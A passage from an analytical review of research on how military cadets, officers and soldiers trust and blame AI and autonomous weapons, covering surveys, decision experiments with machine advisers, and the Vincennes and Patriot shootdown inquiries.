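Officers who approve a weapon out of obligation may keep quiet about its faults, while those who approve it after weighing the risks will probably withdraw their support if it performs badly enough. The experiment did not test which group was larger.

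The conjoint results partly fit the second explanation. Learning that China or Russia also used a technology did not make officers trust it more, and one officer worried that China might already have found a way to defeat it. Competition may therefore give officers a reason to want a weapon but not to trust it. However, in the second experiment, officers who feared that America would fall behind its rivals also trusted AI more, although this is only a correlation.

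### Cadets

Cadets will later command these systems, and many people assume that growing up with computers makes them more trusting. In November 2023, Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 American cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at universities. They trusted the technology more than the war-college officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, and so to accept more strikes on the wrong target, especially when those systems contributed a lot to the mission.

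Lushenko and Sparrow examined cadets' views further in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). On the podcast, Lushenko says their research shows that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare. Sparrow warns against treating this as proof that older officers are behind the times. He says people who grow up with a technology may understand it better, or may have stopped noticing what is wrong with it.

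Cadets differ from war-college officers in age, rank and experience, so comparing the two groups cannot show which of these matters. A lieutenant who has served in combat might answer more like a colonel than like a cadet.

Australian cadets were much more reluctant to deploy in a team with robots when the robots were more independent, according to a 2019 survey of more than 800 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020, *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

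Nearly all trainees were willing to deploy with a robot when a human controlled every function, and only 3.3% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. When the robot could decide how to use force within a predefined area, 51.7% were still willing or somewhat willing. When the robot set its own tasks in any environment and learned from its mistakes, 48.2% of army trainees, 50% of air force trainees and 41.9% of navy trainees were unwilling, which works out at about 47% overall. Galliott and Wyatt write that a majority would not deploy with this last robot, and The Canberra Times' *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with* reported the same, but that is true only if trainees who were unsure are included.

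Wording probably affected the trainees' answers, as it does in public surveys. Twenty-seven trainees were reluctant to deploy with a robot even when a human controlled everything it did. Galliott and Wyatt doubt that these trainees would refuse to serve in a unit with remotely operated gun turrets, which a human also fully controls.

Asked about benefits that might persuade them, between 83% and 89% of the trainees called it important that autonomous systems could reduce harm to Australian troops, allies and civilians. Fewer than 12% said the same about reducing harm to enemy fighters. Galliott and Wyatt regard this as a warning sign and recommend more ethics training. The weapon's appeal to the trainees, as to the war-college officers, depends heavily on whom it protects.

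### Finnish staff officers

Finland shares a long border with Russia, so its officers have less reason than Australian cadets to regard war as remote. Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 students on the Finnish General Staff Officer Course between 2023 and 2025 for *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*. Most had served for ten to fifteen years. The response rate was 69%, which is high for a voluntary survey.

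The officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks if people stayed involved in the decisions. Many said they would rely on an AI's picture of the battlefield only if they knew how the AI worked and had seen it tested. Some thought AI could give orders to autonomous systems but not to soldiers. Others did not object to AI giving orders when the situation left practically no alternative, since a human would issue the same order.

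Turunen and Keinonen summarise the officers' condition as having a human on the loop. Several officers went further and said a human should always have the last word, which is closer to a human in the loop. A survey that reports support for "human involvement" can hide this difference.

Attitudes shifted in the autumn of 2025, when most officers rejected limiting AI to routine data collection and monitoring. Many argued that limits would give the enemy an advantage. The survey did not follow the same people over time, so some of the change may be due to a different class of students. The questions also told officers to assume that there was no legal obstacle and that other NATO members had approved similar systems, which removed two of the usual reasons for caution.

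### Soldiers who have handled the weapons

In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) at the US Army's armaments centre in New Jersey questioned 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events to measure their trust. The soldiers were training with real weapons or simulations of them, whereas war-college students rate hypothetical ones.

- In a tabletop exercise, 13 soldiers planned attacks first without robots, then with the robots the Army expects to have in 2030 and 2040.
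- At a demonstration, 10 experienced soldiers watched live drops from four drones and heard explanations of their failures.
- In a virtual battlefield, 26 soldiers used an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot while the researchers recorded their performance and how much they relied on the machines.
- In mock battles, 18 soldiers took part, and 11 of them answered trust questions before training, after training and after missions of increasing size.
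- At an engineering event, 23 soldiers used the four-legged robot and mission-planning software.
- At live-fire events, 18 soldiers used a drone and six used the armed robot.

Asking soldiers repeatedly can show whether their trust follows a machine's performance, which a single survey cannot. The live-fire event suited this method especially well because the researchers assigned soldiers to groups whose drones succeeded at different rates. The event ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six soldiers completed a round of practice. The paper describes how the team gathered the data but does not yet report how much the soldiers trusted the machines.

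Mezzacappa and colleagues reported problems with their questionnaire, which they wrote with experienced soldiers. They asked respondents, among other things, whether they would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy" for tasks such as providing covering fire. Statistical analysis grouped the answers into four themes: whether the device follows the plan, how dangerous it is, how it compares with a soldier, and a fourth that the researchers could not make sense of. Some items also combined two questions. The researchers concluded that the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust.

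The same laboratory asked more than 130 people, mostly American soldiers, what they wanted from these weapons. Their answers ranged from complete refusal to use an autonomous weapon to full acceptance of its decisions (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*). Most regarded the machines as useful equipment rather than teammates. They worried about batteries, weather, lost connections and weight as well as the AI, because they would have to carry and maintain the whole weapon.

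Soldiers and officers wanted the machine to distinguish targets from non-targets, explain how it reached its conclusions and let them stop it at any stage. They also asked for its success and failure rates on similar missions and for tests by outsiders with no stake in the result. Some expected to stay close to the machine and watch it more carefully than other equipment, which would use up some of the labour it is supposed to save.

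In written answers, respondents wanted the weapon to distinguish friend from foe at least 90% of the time, and some demanded 100% accuracy for friendly troops and civilians. Yet when 22 of them said how confident an AI must be before they would act on its output, their average answer was between 70% and 80%. If an AI's confidence figures are accurate, the labels it gives with 75% confidence are wrong one time in four.

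The answers may still be consistent. The second question covered every stage of an attack, and a soldier could reasonably send a drone to look more closely at an object with a 75% chance of being an enemy vehicle without firing at it. But an interface that used one threshold for both looking and firing would be dangerous. A sample of twenty-two people is also too small to set any threshold.

### Who would answer for a mistake

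These studies contain much less about blame than about trust. No service members in these studies judged a wrongful strike after the fact, as members of the public did in the scenario experiments. Blame comes up mostly in comments. One war-college officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable", as if accuracy could partly make up for a lack of accountability. Many of the Finnish officers insisted that a human must always bear responsibility for lethal force.

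In *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes* (2021), Galliott and Wyatt asked cadets directly about responsibility for an error that an autonomous system made while operating in its assigned area according to the manufacturer's instructions. The cadets ranked the possible culprits from 1 ("most responsible") to 7 ("somewhat responsible"). The rankings can show whom cadets blame first, but not whether they perceive a responsibility gap, because even the lowest rank assigns some responsibility.

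In another paper from the project, Galliott and Wyatt report that these future officers care more about reliable, transparent decisions and being able to monitor a system than about ease of use. The paper's list of possible features included a way to find out who had authorised a robot's actions.

Lushenko found that officers who thought Congress should approve the use of AI also trusted it more, by 0.14 on his scale. He suggests that approval from Congress could help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. However, he measured this opinion instead of varying it at random, and the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

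Rank could affect the answers because it changes what a person would be blamed for. A colonel who expects people to judge him as they judged General Smith for sending an AI has a reason to avoid fully autonomous weapons even if they work well. A lieutenant who supervises the weapon may worry more about being blamed as the nearest human when it fails. Cadets have not yet commanded anyone, and they might tolerate inaccurate systems less once they have to explain a mistaken strike. None of these studies tests this, but an experiment could give officers of several ranks the same weapon and vary who would face the inquiry.

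An officer who approves a weapon despite private doubts is open to much the same blame as the commander who ignored the test report about vans in the rain. This gives him good reason to leave his doubts out of a signed approval, though he can admit them in an anonymous survey.

### What ground controllers said and what they used

In 2017, the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald published "Why Troops Don't Trust Drones" in *Foreign Affairs*, based on a survey of about 450 ground controllers, who direct air strikes near friendly troops, and observers, who supply them with targeting information. The article set off a dispute about whether soldiers' stated trust predicts what they use.

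*Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) quotes some of Schneider and Macdonald's results. When the risk to both aircrew and ground troops was high, 63% preferred an aircraft with a pilot on board. The preference was strongest, at almost 90%, when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one piloted A-10 attack aircraft than ten remotely piloted aircraft. Schneider and Macdonald concluded that troops wanted a pilot who shared their danger.

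Askonas and Howard, one of whom had been a ground controller in Iraq, blamed unfamiliarity. They compared the A-10 question to asking a cavalryman in 1913 whether he wanted one horse or ten motor cars. They also counted one documented case of a drone hitting American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, and dozens involving piloted aircraft. There were more piloted aircraft, so the count does not establish which was safer per strike. A reply published by the think tank CNAS (2018) accepted that drone pilots had too narrow a view of the battlefield, but argued that better drones could solve much of the problem.

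Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, answered that they were studying perceptions, whether or not they were correct. They separated confidence, the belief that a drone can complete a mission, from trust, the willingness to use it for one. On average, only 20% of the strikes their respondents had controlled were by drones. Respondents with more drone experience preferred drones slightly more often, but the difference could have been due to chance.

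Several drone pilots then used combat records to join the argument in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018). They reasoned that if trust means willingness to use a weapon, heavy use is evidence of trust. In the fighting for Sirte in Libya, more than 70% of Reaper drone strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to injure friendly troops, and some were within 25 metres of them. The ground commander must explicitly permit such strikes. The drones' share of American air strikes in the Middle East also rose from about 7% in 2015 to 9% in 2016, although more fighter aircraft had become available.

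They criticised the survey's method too. It included observers, who are not certified to direct strikes, and it recruited respondents by asking earlier ones to recommend others, which tends to gather people with similar views. A Reaper has a human crew that talks to the controller by radio, so the survey measured trust between people more than trust in a machine.

The combat records do not settle the question of trust either. Anderson and colleagues explain that a Reaper's small missile can hit an enemy when a fighter's bombs would also kill friendly troops. A controller may then have only one usable weapon, and would call for it whether or not he trusted it. Drone strikes increased as the fighting moved into cities, where small missiles were most useful. The pilots were also defending their own work. Both sides could be right about different years, since the survey ended in early 2015 and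 most of the strikes came later.

The survey recorded preferences without the pressure of battle, and the strike data don't include the alternatives to each choice or the reasons for it. A better test would give everyone the same options and record both their trust in the machine and their use of it. The Army's virtual battlefield does some of this, as do decision tasks such as an aircraft-identification experiment at West Point.

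## Decision tasks with a machine adviser or teammate

In a decision task, a participant judges a target, receives advice from a machine and judges again. The researchers know the right answer, so they can count how often the advice changed a decision and how often the change was a mistake.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

The West Point experiment repeats a task from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. Horowitz and Kahn gave the task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

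1. They learned to tell the aircraft apart by three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.
2. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out after each one whether they had been right.
3. They then had ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. The pictures hid part of the aircraft, and the hardest ones hid one of the three features completely.
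4. In each round they answered "friendly" or "enemy". In about eight rounds out of nine, a teammate then gave its own identification. The text called this teammate either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and said that it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.
5. They kept their first answer or changed it. In the rounds without advice, the first answer stood.

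The software made the advice right or wrong at random, so an adviser described as thoroughly tested and one described as still in testing were both right about half the time.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so most often for the human analyst when the adviser was thoroughly tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people regard even a half-trained algorithm as less prone to error than a half-trained person.

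Their main hypothesis was that people who knew nothing about AI would reject its advice, people who knew a little would overestimate it, and people who knew a lot would use it selectively. They combined each participant's familiarity with AI, experience of using it and answers to two quiz questions into one index. The probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% and then fell to 16% at the top. The fall at the top is the least certain part of the curve because few people scored that high. The average score was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 participants got both quiz questions right.

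Confidence also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who had identified none of the five practice aircraft correctly did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had identified all five. People with above-average trust in AI, measured with a set of attitude questions, changed their answers much more often when the AI was described as thoroughly tested, while those with below-average trust paid little attention to the testing. If soldiers behave in the same way, good test results will mostly persuade those who already trust AI.

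The 23% measures how often people relied on the machine, not how often they relied on it too much. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, and guessing would have produced 2.5. A person who is guessing does no worse, on average, by switching to advice that is also a guess. Researchers can find automation bias only in rounds where people could have known the advice was wrong.

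### The same task at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to identify aircraft differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested that assumption in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course at West Point to take the same test for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course, and 236 finished it. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

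Cadets changed their answers in 14% of the rounds with advice, compared with 23% for the young public. (The paper also gives rates of 6.5% and 11.6%, apparently on a narrower definition, but the ratio is similar.) Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made little difference to the young public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust. The description was uninformative in the experiment, so responding to it did not make the cadets more accurate, but it would be a good habit in an army with honest test reports.

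To count errors, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which a participant could check the aircraft against a guide. They reported these results for AI advice:

| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to match wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Same error, as an adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not change after correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

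The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. Because the advice was wrong in only about half of the rounds, the error rate in rounds with wrong advice is roughly twice as high. The 18.2% and 8.3% come from a statistical model that covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and knowledge of AI. They better measure how often bad advice misled people.

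Even these figures probably understate the danger, because they seem to include rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and the advice only confirmed it. If first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, when the young public was right 52% of the time and the cadets 77%, wrong advice would have overturned about 35% of the public's correct answers and about 11% of the cadets'. This rough estimate suggests that the cadets' advantage was larger than the published rates imply.

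The last row of the table is more misleading. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets rejected correct advice as often as the public did. But the 702 young people had five easier rounds each, and four rounds in nine came with AI advice, so there were about 1,560 easier rounds with advice. The total of 1,592 must therefore cover nearly all of them, whether or not the advice contradicted the first answer. The advice was correct in roughly 800, so 718 rejections would mean that people rejected correct advice nine times out of ten.

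That is implausible, and it results from how the researchers coded the answers. They counted a participant as following the advice only if she changed her answer to match it. Someone who correctly answered "enemy", saw that the AI agreed and kept her answer would count as having rejected the AI. Most of the 718 were probably right from the start. The 45.1% and 44.4% are therefore not rates of algorithm aversion, and their similarity does not show that the two groups were equally reluctant to accept good advice. The figures also do not support the paper's conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have kept an answer out of confidence rather than distrust of the AI.

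The difference in automation bias is better supported, although it is based on only 20 errors by cadets. Its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest the cadets' military training and their education about AI, but accept that they cannot prove either explanation. The spread of chatbots could also have contributed, since they came into general use between the public's test in 2022 and the cadets' in 2025. The researchers reply that identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI.

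The groups also differed in ways unrelated to the date. The cadets all attended one selective American academy and 72% were men, while the young public came from nine countries and 43% were men. The cadets had also been much better at the task during practice. The gap remained after the statistical model adjusted for other factors, but none of those factors predicted errors. In particular, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow its wrong advice. This is some evidence against AI education as the explanation, though the study measured knowledge crudely, with a short quiz and some questions about experience. Testing the same cadets before and after a course, or assigning the course at random, would show more clearly whether education matters.

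The cadets scored slightly higher than the young public on general trust in AI (0.61 compared with 0.59) but followed its wrong advice less than half as often. Their views on whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans matched their behaviour better. More cadets disagreed than agreed, by 7 percentage points, while more of the young public agreed than disagreed, by 27 points. An army that wants to predict reliance may learn more by asking soldiers how accurate they think a particular system is than whether they trust AI.

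### Simulated drone strikes

Participants in the aircraft task could check the easier pictures for themselves, but those in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) could no longer check what they had seen. The paper reports one laboratory experiment with 135 students and one online experiment with 423 Americans.

Each participant directed a simulated drone over 12 destinations. At each one, eight aerial photographs of buildings appeared one after another, each for about two-thirds of a second. Half carried a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

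After the participant answered, a robot agreed or disagreed. The participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. The robot had said it could process such images but might make mistakes. In fact, its responses were random, and it agreed half the time. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them photographs of civilians, including children, and of the damage done by a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so that participants could not avoid doing harm by never firing.

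| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identifications that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants almost always kept their answers when the robot agreed, so the loss of accuracy came from the half of the rounds in which it disagreed. Across all rounds, accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online.

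Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and it was, given the robot's real ability, but participants had little chance of discovering that ability. Two observers who were each right 72% of the time and made mistakes independently would disagree in about five of twelve rounds, and the robot disagreed in six. Participants were also unsure of themselves, rating their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100. Online participants rated the robot's skill 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. It is sensible to defer to a partner who seems better at the job, but participants were mistaken to believe in the robot's skill without evidence.

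Participants deferred selectively. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started out more confident (66 out of 100 in the laboratory) than those who changed it (49). Participants were also more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often, but they gave the ratings after the task, so some may have been justifying choices they had already made.

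When a robot disagreed with them, participants were also more willing to change an identification from enemy to civilian than from civilian to enemy. In this task, at least, unreliable advice was therefore more likely to prevent a strike than to cause one, although sparing a real enemy could also do harm.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, people responded in the same way to a life-size humanoid in the room and to a projection of it. Online, participants reversed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with the projected humanoid, 68.9% with a plain device that spoke in the same way, and 65.1% with the same device when it explained the task aloud but gave its verdicts in a text box. The slightly higher rates in the first two conditions seem to have come from the machine's conversation, since the device without a face had about the same effect as the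 humanoid.

The reversal rates in the drone task are higher than those in the aircraft task, but the two are calculated over different sets of rounds. Horowitz and Kahn's 23% includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer. Random advice contradicts half of all first answers, so their participants changed their minds in at most 46% of the rounds in which the advice contradicted them. People still changed their answers more often in the drone task, perhaps because they could not look at the symbol again and the robot repeated its objection if they ignored it.

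### Three months with an adviser

Holbrook's participants had only just met their robot, but the 62 American military cadets in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) had worked with an adviser for three months during a course in military strategy. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Both kinds of adviser gathered intelligence, validated targets and analysed threats in a simulated command centre.

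The cadets then faced a dilemma on paper with five options. These ranged from all the soldiers dying and all the civilians living (about 6 million deaths) to all the civilians dying and all the soldiers living (about 4 million deaths). The cadets chose once alone, again after their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and a third time after it recommended minimising civilian deaths.

The first recommendation led 30 of the 62 cadets to change their choice, 49% of those advised by a robot and 48% of those advised by a human. The second led 28 of those 30 to change again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original choice. About a third of all the cadets finished with a choice that protected civilians more than their original one.

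The two groups of cadets differed more in what they wrote about their advisers than in what they did. Some in the robot group doubted that a machine could judge right and wrong, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." One cadet in the human group called the adviser an idiot, but nobody in that group questioned his basic capacity for moral reasoning. The robot group still moved as often as the human group, in line with the cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues describe. But the human group had only 21 cadets, so the cadet study could have missed a modest difference.

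The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study cannot show whether the cadets relied on the adviser too much. Every cadet also received the two recommendations in the same order. Some may have moved back because, as Tossell and colleagues suggest, the second argument was closer to what they had first believed, and so may have resisted it less whoever gave it. A group that answered three times without advice would have shown how much people change their answers when asked again.

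### Feeling responsible for the decision

Working with a machine may also change how people feel about their own part in a decision. Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions and causing events through them the "sense of agency", or felt agency. People asked about it directly may try to present themselves in a good light, so researchers also use an effect called intentional binding. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, a 2012 paper, explains that people judge the time between an action and its result to be shorter when they acted voluntarily than when the same movement was involuntary. A short estimate suggests strong felt agency. In a 2012 flight simulation, felt agency measured this way fell as the automation took over more of the flying.

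In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) adapted the method for 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Each cadet saw a radar grid of 2,500 squares, 100 of which held a group of ten allies. Two-thirds of the rounds also contained one enemy. If the cadet held fire, the enemy killed five allies. If the cadet attacked, the enemy died, but nearby allies might die too. The cadets worked without help, with a system that supplied information about the enemy and the risk, or with one that recommended a decision. The researchers collected time estimates and ratings of responsibility. They expected cadets using a more autonomous system to feel less agency, accept less responsibility and attack more often.

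The group's next experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), compared aggressive and conservative AI advisers. Cadets played drone operators and weighed the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage, working alone or with one of the AIs. In the morally difficult rounds, the AI's advice influenced their decisions. They also said they felt less responsible when working with either AI than when working alone, so this effect did not require an AI that urged them to attack.

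Felt agency, measured indirectly, was higher in morally difficult rounds than in the others. This is compatible with the responsibility ratings, because it compares kinds of round, while the ratings compare working with and without an AI. A cadet can feel strongly that a hard choice was her own and still say that the AI shares responsibility for it. Cadets are also unlikely to have given lower ratings to look good, since future officers would normally want to appear responsible.

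If operators feel the same way, they may think the software has taken over part of their responsibility, though the medical scenario experiment suggests the public still places it on them. They might then check the software's advice less carefully and be surprised when the public blames them.

### Trust and self-blame

Responsibility for a decision is broader than blame for a failure. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, came closer to measuring blame by asking people about shared errors right after a task. Their 31 participants, recruited through Facebook, guided aircraft to a landing strip past a zone where enemy fire could destroy them. Software suggested routes, which participants could accept, reject or ignore.

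The software appeared as one of six teammates, each with a human or machine face and one, two or three stars. Participants had two stars, so the teammate was a subordinate, an equal or a superior. All six made errors at the same rates, so differences in accuracy could not explain differences in trust.

Participants accepted only about a fifth of the suggestions, but they accepted more from humanlike teammates and from those with one star, the lower rank. In easy missions with passenger jets, the statistical model estimates that they accepted about 41% of the suggestions from a humanlike subordinate, 31% from a humanlike superior and 23% from a machinelike superior. Gall and Stanton had expected people to trust the higher rank more. They suggest that Australians may resist instructions from above because they tend not to accept authority without question.

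The humanlike subordinate also received less blame. In hard missions, its blame rating on a seven-point scale was 0.92 points lower than the humanlike superior's and 0.73 points lower than the machinelike subordinate's. Gall and Stanton conclude that people accept more of the blame for failure when their teammate is humanlike and junior.

That conclusion goes beyond what the researchers asked. Participants rated whether their partner was responsible for errors and to blame for problems, but not whether they themselves were. Someone who blames a partner less may blame himself more, or blame the difficulty of the mission, or blame nobody. The effect of rank is also doubtful. After each mission, participants rated their teammate as a leader or a follower, and the ratings did not vary with the number of stars. The researchers suspect that people were rating the teammate's performance, not its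 rank. The analysis of trust also appears to treat more than 8,000 decisions by 31 people as separate cases, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

Earlier experiments that Gall and Stanton review did ask people about their own responsibility, to test for a self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for success and pass on the blame for failure. In one by Lei and Rau (2021), people worked with a small humanoid robot that was their subordinate, equal or supervisor. When the task succeeded, they took more responsibility than they gave the robot, whatever its role. When the task failed, they did the same with a subordinate or equal, but gave a supervisor more responsibility than they took. An older study by Hinds and colleagues (2004) also found that people felt less responsible when working with a robot supervisor and blamed it more. The bias therefore seems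 to depend on who is in charge. This suggests that military operators would blame themselves less when software issues orders than when it offers suggestions, even if both kinds of software were equally accurate.

In Gall and Stanton's results, the most trusted kind of teammate was also among the least blamed, which is evidence against the idea that people who trust a machine more blame themselves less because they shift the blame to it. The Belgian cadets felt less responsible with an AI than without one, but this doesn't show whether the most trusting cadets felt least responsible. Both effects could occur together, with an adviser making a person feel less responsible for the decision and trust protecting the adviser from blame when the decision goes wrong.

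Self-blame can also increase reliance. Horowitz and Kahn cite research by Chong and colleagues (2022) in which people often wrongly blamed themselves and kept relying on an AI that was performing badly. An operator who thinks she caused the last error has a reason to defer to the machine next time, which makes the team perform worse if the machine was at fault.

These findings compare conditions or kinds of teammate, so they cannot show whether individuals who trust the machine more blame themselves less. A direct test would measure each person's trust before the task, tell some of them afterwards that they had killed civilians on the machine's advice, and ask for separate ratings of how much they blame themselves, the machine, its makers and the commander. The aircraft and drone-strike experiments already collected trust scores and decisions, so they would need to add only the last two steps.

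### Without deaths, superiors or an inquiry

The participants knew they were looking at a screen and that nobody would die. Holbrook and colleagues say their task did not resemble real military procedures and was not particularly stressful. They expect stress and heavy workload to make people treat machines as more human and trust them more, but their experiments did not test this.

Researchers can make the choices more realistic even when the consequences are not. For *Split-Second Decisions*, a study of time pressure and AI assistance, five officers rated 128 possible strikes that combined the target's importance with risks to civilians, buildings and allies. Five other officers then said whether they would attack in the cases the first group had found morally difficult. The researchers kept 15 in which at least one officer chose to attack, and the officers chose to attack only 20% of the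 time. Researchers can compare participants' choices with these professional judgments, though these do not establish a correct answer.

The tasks may miss some of the errors that matter most in war. Participants in the aircraft and drone tasks gave their own answer before they received advice, whereas software such as the system that mislabelled the van marks a target first and then asks the operator to approve it. An operator with no prior opinion to defend may accept the label more readily. As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, the aircraft task also could not detect failures to act when a machine gives no alert.

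Participants also could not become complacent in ten or twelve rounds with an adviser that was right half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has watched a classifier succeed 500 times may check the next label less carefully than any of these participants did. The cadets' 8.3% is therefore not an estimate of how often they would make a mistake by following a generally accurate system.

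The strike tasks also lacked a commander who had authorised the system, set the time limit or wanted results. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, a 2020 study, used a design that could be adapted to include one. Participants either decided freely whether to give another person a painful shock or received orders to do so from an officer or a civilian. The researchers measured participants' sense of agency through time estimates and asked how responsible they felt. A drone task could also vary who gives the order and include cases in which the commander and the machine disagree.

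Participants also had no reason to protect themselves. An operator in a real unit knows that investigators may read the log of her decisions. If she follows the software and it is wrong, she can point to its recommendation, but if she overrules it and is wrong, she can cite only her own judgement. She might accept advice she doubts, and the log would then appear to show trust. She might also refuse to approve any doubtful strike, because the approval would carry her name. Either motive could affect decisions more than a robot's face or a cadet's knowledge of AI.

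## Who was blamed after real incidents

Investigators read the logs after a real attack, and sometimes the logs contradict the crew's account. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radar, computers and missiles, recorded data throughout. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, could therefore compare the system's measurements with what the crew had believed.

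### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, told their captain, Will Rogers, that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. One sailor had picked up a military code, probably because he had left his equipment set to the area around Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left, which Iranian fighters also used. Another called out falling altitudes while the recorded altitude rose. Rogers had less than four minutes between hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

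Fogarty attributed the error to the crew. He concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Under stress, the crew had expected an attack and interpreted the evidence to fit, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". The crew relied on each other's spoken reports instead of Aegis's measurements, and Aegis gave no advice to follow or reject, so the error was neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion.

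The finding that the system worked and the people failed is harder to support if the display counts as part of the system. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so a sailor had to read it from a small monitor and report it. Fogarty recommended that the Navy study ways to put altitude on the large screens.

The Reagan administration expressed regret but defended the attack as self-defence. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that Iran shared the blame because it had let an airliner fly over a battle. The government also said the ship had been in international waters, until Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that it had been in Iranian waters.

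Nobody in the crew faced serious consequences. The Pentagon dropped a proposed letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence, and Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. Relatives of the dead sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, because American law protects the government from suits over wartime combat and the court extended that protection to its suppliers. In 1996 the United States, without admitting liability, settled a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. It agreed to pay $300,000 for each Iranian victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not.

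### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq believed incorrect data, whereas the Vincennes crew had overlooked correct data. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot.

In the first case, the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery had no data link to other units that might have corrected the error, and the Tornado's own identification transponder had probably failed. The crew followed the rules for self-defence, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified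 the aircraft if the crew had waited.

In the second case, the system displayed a missile that did not exist. According to the analyst Paul Scharre in *Army of None*, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew was formally on the loop, but nobody gave an order to shoot.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review of Patriot in 2005. The board listed three shortcomings:

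- The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, as earlier exercises had already shown.
- Batteries received too little information from other units about what was in the air.
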